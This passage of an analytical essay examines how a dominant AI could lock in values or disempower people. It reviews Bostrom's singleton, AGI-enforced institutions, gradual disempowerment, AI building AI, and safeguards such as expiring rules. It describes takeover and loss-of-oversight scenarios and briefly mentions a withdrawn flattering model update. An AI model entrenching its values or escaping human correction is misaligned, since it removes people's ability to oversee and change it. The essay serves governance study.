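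No study has observed lock-in. To do so, researchers would have to remove or change the AI and find that people's habits or beliefs did not recover, or that the next model restored the old state. A fall in the diversity of messages could result from lock-in, a passing fashion, or a change in who uses the site. Commercial chatbots have existed for less than four years, which is too short to rule out a slow process.

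The companies hold much of the missing evidence. They know which conversations, ratings and synthetic texts went into each model, can follow the same users across several versions, and decide who gets an update first. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies run randomised trials to test whether updates reduce the diversity of what people write. A company could leave a random group of consenting users on an older version for several months. Outside researchers could run smaller trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with search results.

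Only a developer could measure the whole gain. It could train two models by the same method, one with the text and ratings collected since its last release and one without them. Comparing the two would show how the new data change the model, and a randomised release would show how much of the new data the previous model had caused. Both experiments could use small models, though a small model might amplify its data differently from a large one. An outsider could use Hardt's method of comparing three successive versions, but developers also change their training methods, data sources and instructions between versions, and the result would include the effects of those changes.

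## Arguments about permanent lock-in under a dominant AI

The main argument that lock-in would be permanent has four steps. First, one AI system comes to mediate most of what people read and most of what institutions decide. Second, less of the information entering the feedback loop is independent of the AI. Third, the courts, agencies, newspapers and companies that could correct the AI come to depend on it for their work. Fourth, the AI's values return after every disturbance, because everyone who might oppose them relies on the AI.

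| Step | Observed so far | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| One AI mediates most information and decisions | AI wrote or edited perhaps a tenth to a third of English web pages, but people use several providers | One system, or several near-identical ones, will dominate most fields |
| Outside signals weaken | Programmers ask fewer questions in public, and people absorb chatbots' words | Little independent evidence will remain |
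| Institutions that could correct the AI depend on it | By one developer's own count, its AI writes most of its code | Developers, courts and regulators will be unable to act without it |
| The AI's values return after every disturbance | Nothing | The whole step |

If each step had a 70% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have a 24% chance. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Lock-in could also happen without some of these steps, and most writers on the subject had such routes in mind.

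### A world with one decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency, the singleton, at the highest level. The singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop.

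A singleton can also form without conquest. If all advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values and the people who hold them as one agency. A dominant AI that made everyone's values converge might create this kind of singleton without holding any office. To meet his definition, though, the people who agreed would also have to be able to stop challengers from emerging.

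Bostrom worries mainly that a bad singleton would lack the outside pressures that limit failure today. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals may overtake it, some of its people emigrate, technology arrives from abroad, and more successful neighbours give reformers a model to follow. A singleton, as a single world order, would have no neighbours to exert these pressures, so he suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself.

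Nick Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. His historical evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The trend is real but unsteady. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 since 1945, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it prevent internal challenges, but gives no probability.

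### Copying goals without error

In the past, even a regime that crushed its enemies had trouble preserving its aims. Founders died, their successors disagreed, and later readers reinterpreted old texts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could remove these obstacles. They claim that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

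The claim about preservation relies on the ordinary ability of computers to detect a damaged file and replace it with a good copy. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being lost in any year, losses are independent, and the surviving copies are used to replace the lost ones every year. A single copy lasts about 1,000 years on average, and two last about a million. With five, the chance of losing them all within a trillion years is about one in 1,000. Retraining, by contrast, passes errors on from one model to the next.

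The calculation fails if one cause can destroy or change every copy. A world war or a ruler who orders a new version might do so. Finnveden and colleagues accept that worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could interrupt an otherwise stable institution. Spreading the copies widely protects them against local disasters, but not against a decision by whoever controls them all.

The meaning of a text can change even when its wording stays the same, as happens when judges apply a constitution to cases its drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving an interpreter as well. An institution could store a complete AI system that held the original values, restart it when a new question arose, and ask it what those values required. Other AI systems could do the work of officials and police, so the institution would not depend on persuading each new generation to serve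 it.

The argument about storage is strong, but the argument about institutions depends on more assumptions. Somebody has to give an AI the intended values and be able to tell that it has them. A group also has to gain enough economic and military power to protect the institution from everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in would be possible, not that anyone will choose it. The lock-in they describe is also largely deliberate, whereas in the model by Qiu and colleagues a population locks in by accident because it counts the same evidence twice.

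### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to lock-in that requires neither a plot nor an especially powerful single AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep running. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. People control these systems explicitly through voting and consumer choice, and less visibly because the systems depend on their participation. Both kinds of control can weaken as AI replaces human work and thought.

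A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from companies that ran on AI, it would have less reason to do so. It would also have less to fear from a strike, and automated security forces would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens.

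These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that gain wealth from AI can use that wealth to influence laws, and weaker laws let them replace more people with AI. AI-generated culture can make the change seem normal, which reduces the demand for political limits. The economy, culture and politics used to partly correct one another, but now they all push in the same direction.

The historical comparison offers some evidence for this argument, but it supports a tendency rather than a law. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived. This suggests that a lot could depend on the state of a country's institutions when AI takes over much of its work. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

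Their scenario also differs from the lock-in of a particular set of values, because only the loss of human influence has to persist. The AI systems could change their aims repeatedly while people remained powerless to influence them, much as a city can lose the ability to run its traffic signals by hand even though the program that runs them keeps changing.

### A future that narrows

According to *What is lock in*, the philosopher William MacAskill defines lock-in more broadly in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as an ideology or value system taking control of part or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time. AGI is one path to this, and cultural evolution is another. Cultures differ in how hard they work to entrench themselves, and those that do it best tend to last, so the world may gradually fill with cultures that resist change.

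A similar selection could act on AI products. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought it back because users complained. If people resist losing some models more than others, those models will tend to stay available longer, whether or not anyone designed them to be hard to give up.

In a later paper, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain the outcome still is, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. A one-third chance that events settle the matter completely by 2100, with no change otherwise, would reduce the expected variance by a third. So would events that were certain to happen but only shifted the odds to about 79–21, in one direction or the other. The estimate therefore doesn't mean he gives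 permanent lock-in a one-third chance. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or people losing power to AI.

MacAskill's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, published by Forethought, lists six mechanisms that could cause lock-in: institutions enforced by AGI, global concentration of power in a few hands, large-scale space settlement, beings that never die, new kinds of beings made to order, and deep, lasting changes that people make to themselves. MacAskill isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks them likely enough to justify work on steering them. He also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a regime that can last only a century uses that time to develop the means to last a thousand years, and so on, without ever having a technology that guarantees permanence.

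All of this is a judgement about unprecedented events, and no data could have produced the figure of one third. The figure is useful mainly for showing how much MacAskill thinks is at stake and how much he expects to remain open.

### AI that helps to build AI

The people best placed to correct an AI are usually its developers, such as the staff who withdrew OpenAI's flattering update. Developers increasingly use earlier models to help build new ones. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision as of August, up from under 1% in February.

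OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. The company says people still set the research priorities and direct the system's work. These figures and claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%, so its measurement is part of the feedback loop being measured.

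An AI that writes a large share of the code doesn't necessarily have an equally large effect on progress. If writing code were half the work of building a model, and AI did 80% of that half instantly, the whole job would take 60% as long, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. It would be faster only if the AI also helped choose ideas, run experiments and judge the results.

Cunningham and co-authors estimated in 2026 that the loop in which AI improves AI is not yet self-sustaining. In terms of the one-line loop, its gain is still below one, so AI can speed up its own development considerably, but progress still depends on what people contribute.

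Passing that threshold would not by itself lock in any values, because people could go on choosing what an AI's successors should value even as the AI rapidly improved them. But correction could fail if people kept formal approval and lost the ability to judge what they were approving, because the AI had written the code, designed the tests and summarised the results. The companies' figures don't measure this ability. Counting how often staff reject or substantially change the AI's work, and how often they turn out to be right, would come closer to measuring it.

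### What could break the lock

Retraining is an obstacle to permanent lock-in. Models change between versions, sometimes in ways their developers don't intend, and the same values would have to survive thousands of these changes. Anyone who wanted permanence could stop retraining the AI and keep a master copy, but its knowledge would eventually be inadequate for new situations.

This conflict would disappear if an AI's goals sat in a separate file that stayed the same while the AI learned about the world. But language models' knowledge and values are spread through the same parameters, so training that changes one can change the other. Finnveden and colleagues also consider systems without a clean separation. One extreme remedy is to prevent all reasoning that might plausibly change the system's values, which would halt progress in philosophy. It might slow technology too, since using a new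 invention safely often means deciding what counts as safe, fair or worth the risk. A regime that accepted these limits would fall behind any rivals it had.

Competition among AIs could prevent any one system's values from becoming permanent. It helps less if the competitors are nearly identical, train on one another's outputs, or learn from the same users. Competition also creates the pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because a company or state that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that doesn't. People could therefore gradually lose influence over all the competing AIs, even if no single system's values become permanent.

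In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last "forever". If he is right about the aliens, this is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a bad regime that lasted a billion years would still be a serious concern.

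Physical reality is another source of correction. An AI that is wrong about crops or diseases will give advice that fails, and people can observe the failure without asking the AI. Qiu and colleagues give geocentrism, the belief that the sun goes round the earth, as an example of a false belief that a population may converge on, and slavery and racism as examples of harmful ones. Astronomers could overturn geocentrism by looking at the sky, but opponents of slavery could not show it was wrong by observation alone and needed argument, revolt and political power.

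A locked-in regime could therefore have excellent science and terrible values. Finnveden and colleagues' institution would have good reason to correct its beliefs about the world, since accurate beliefs would help it pursue its fixed goals. In the retraining loop, a strong outside signal about facts doesn't guarantee one about goals. Facts and values aren't fully separate, because bad values often rely on false beliefs, for example about the abilities of an enslaved people. Evidence can weaken those beliefs, but a regime that understands the facts may still act on the same values.

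Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water, describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects interpretation, conflict and organised opposition to slow, redirect or reverse the process. People also act on expectations. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of very advanced AI might likewise cause an upheaval before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

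His objection is a good reason to expect reversals, but it doesn't show that AI's opponents would win. His own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in as well as counter-mobilisation. Protest is most effective when somebody needs the protesters' cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need shrinks as AI does more of their work. People may therefore have the most power to resist early on, when the evidence of harm is weakest.

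Societies have also changed partly because rulers die and children never copy their parents exactly. An AI can outlast any ruler and could teach every generation, but people do not copy everything they are taught. In experiments by Glickman and Sharot, people took up between roughly a tenth and three-quarters of the AI's bias, depending on the task and the length of exposure. Nobody knows what share a person would absorb after growing up with the same AI.

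An external shock, such as a war or pandemic, might destroy the infrastructure that a dominant AI needs or discredit the people who run it. But Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe could also build support for a singleton, noting that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Whether a shock ends lock-in or causes it probably depends on who can still organise afterwards.

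### What to hold fixed

Permanence can be good. A stable agreement not to build certain weapons, for instance, could be worth keeping for as long as anyone could build them. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could end arms races and other problems that separate powers can't solve. Since a feedback loop stabilizes bad values as effectively as good ones, a society has to decide which variables it should stabilize.

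One reason to lock in very little is that nobody knows which values are right. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, admits in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue what that good society looks like". A society that locked in its present moral views would probably lock in some serious mistakes. It would be safer to make only a few limits permanent, such as a ban on any person or company using AI to seize power, and leave open what counts as a good life, how to share wealth and how much to rely on AI.

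Rules meant to keep the future open can also rule out some options. Hanson objects that MacAskill, to prevent cultural evolution from locking in values, wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could itself become impossible to remove. MacAskill's concern is still reasonable, because unregulated competition can eliminate options too, but any central power used to address it needs limits of its own.

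Putting time limits on commitments could plausibly guard against permanent lock-in. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among its ways of keeping options open, along with preventing autocracy after AGI and slowing the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth that might follow if AI improved itself. Suppose a rule lapses after 20 years unless people renew it, and they have a 90% chance of renewing it each time. It then lasts 200 years on average. If a dominant AI shaped opinion so that renewal became 99.9% likely, the rule would last 20,000 years on average, despite its expiry date.

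An expiry date therefore works only if some of the people who vote on renewal have formed their views without the AI, or have at least seen evidence that it did not select. A society could make the supply of such evidence harder to change than any policy based on it. For example, it could require independent measurements of health and income, archives that no model can alter, and regular periods in which some schools or agencies work without the AI. These arrangements cost money and would look wasteful while the AI was performing well.

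Timing makes the choice harder. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before anyone has complete information and may be useless later. They recommend acting early, then adapting the rules to new information while preserving society's overarching goals. With lock-in, however, the goals may also need correcting, and an AI that people consult about their goals can influence how they correct them.

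Existing rules for AI vary a lot in who can change them. An American president issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is difficult to amend as a whole, but it has procedures for changing certain provisions. Kolt and colleagues point out that frameworks like these don't specify what information should lead to a change. They don't necessarily count this as a fault, since rules that try to anticipate every case tend to fail, but the gap leaves a lot of power with whoever decides when the evidence is sufficient.

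Developers currently hold much of the power over the dominant models, since they decide what a model refuses, what it treats as settled and when to replace it. Governments could take over some of these decisions, but a government that controlled the only AI its citizens consulted would be in an even better position to lock in its own rule. Dividing the authority would be safer. A developer might propose a change, an outside body with its own data might test it, and an elected legislature might set the limits. People not yet born can't take part, so decisions they would be unable to undo most need a high bar for approval.
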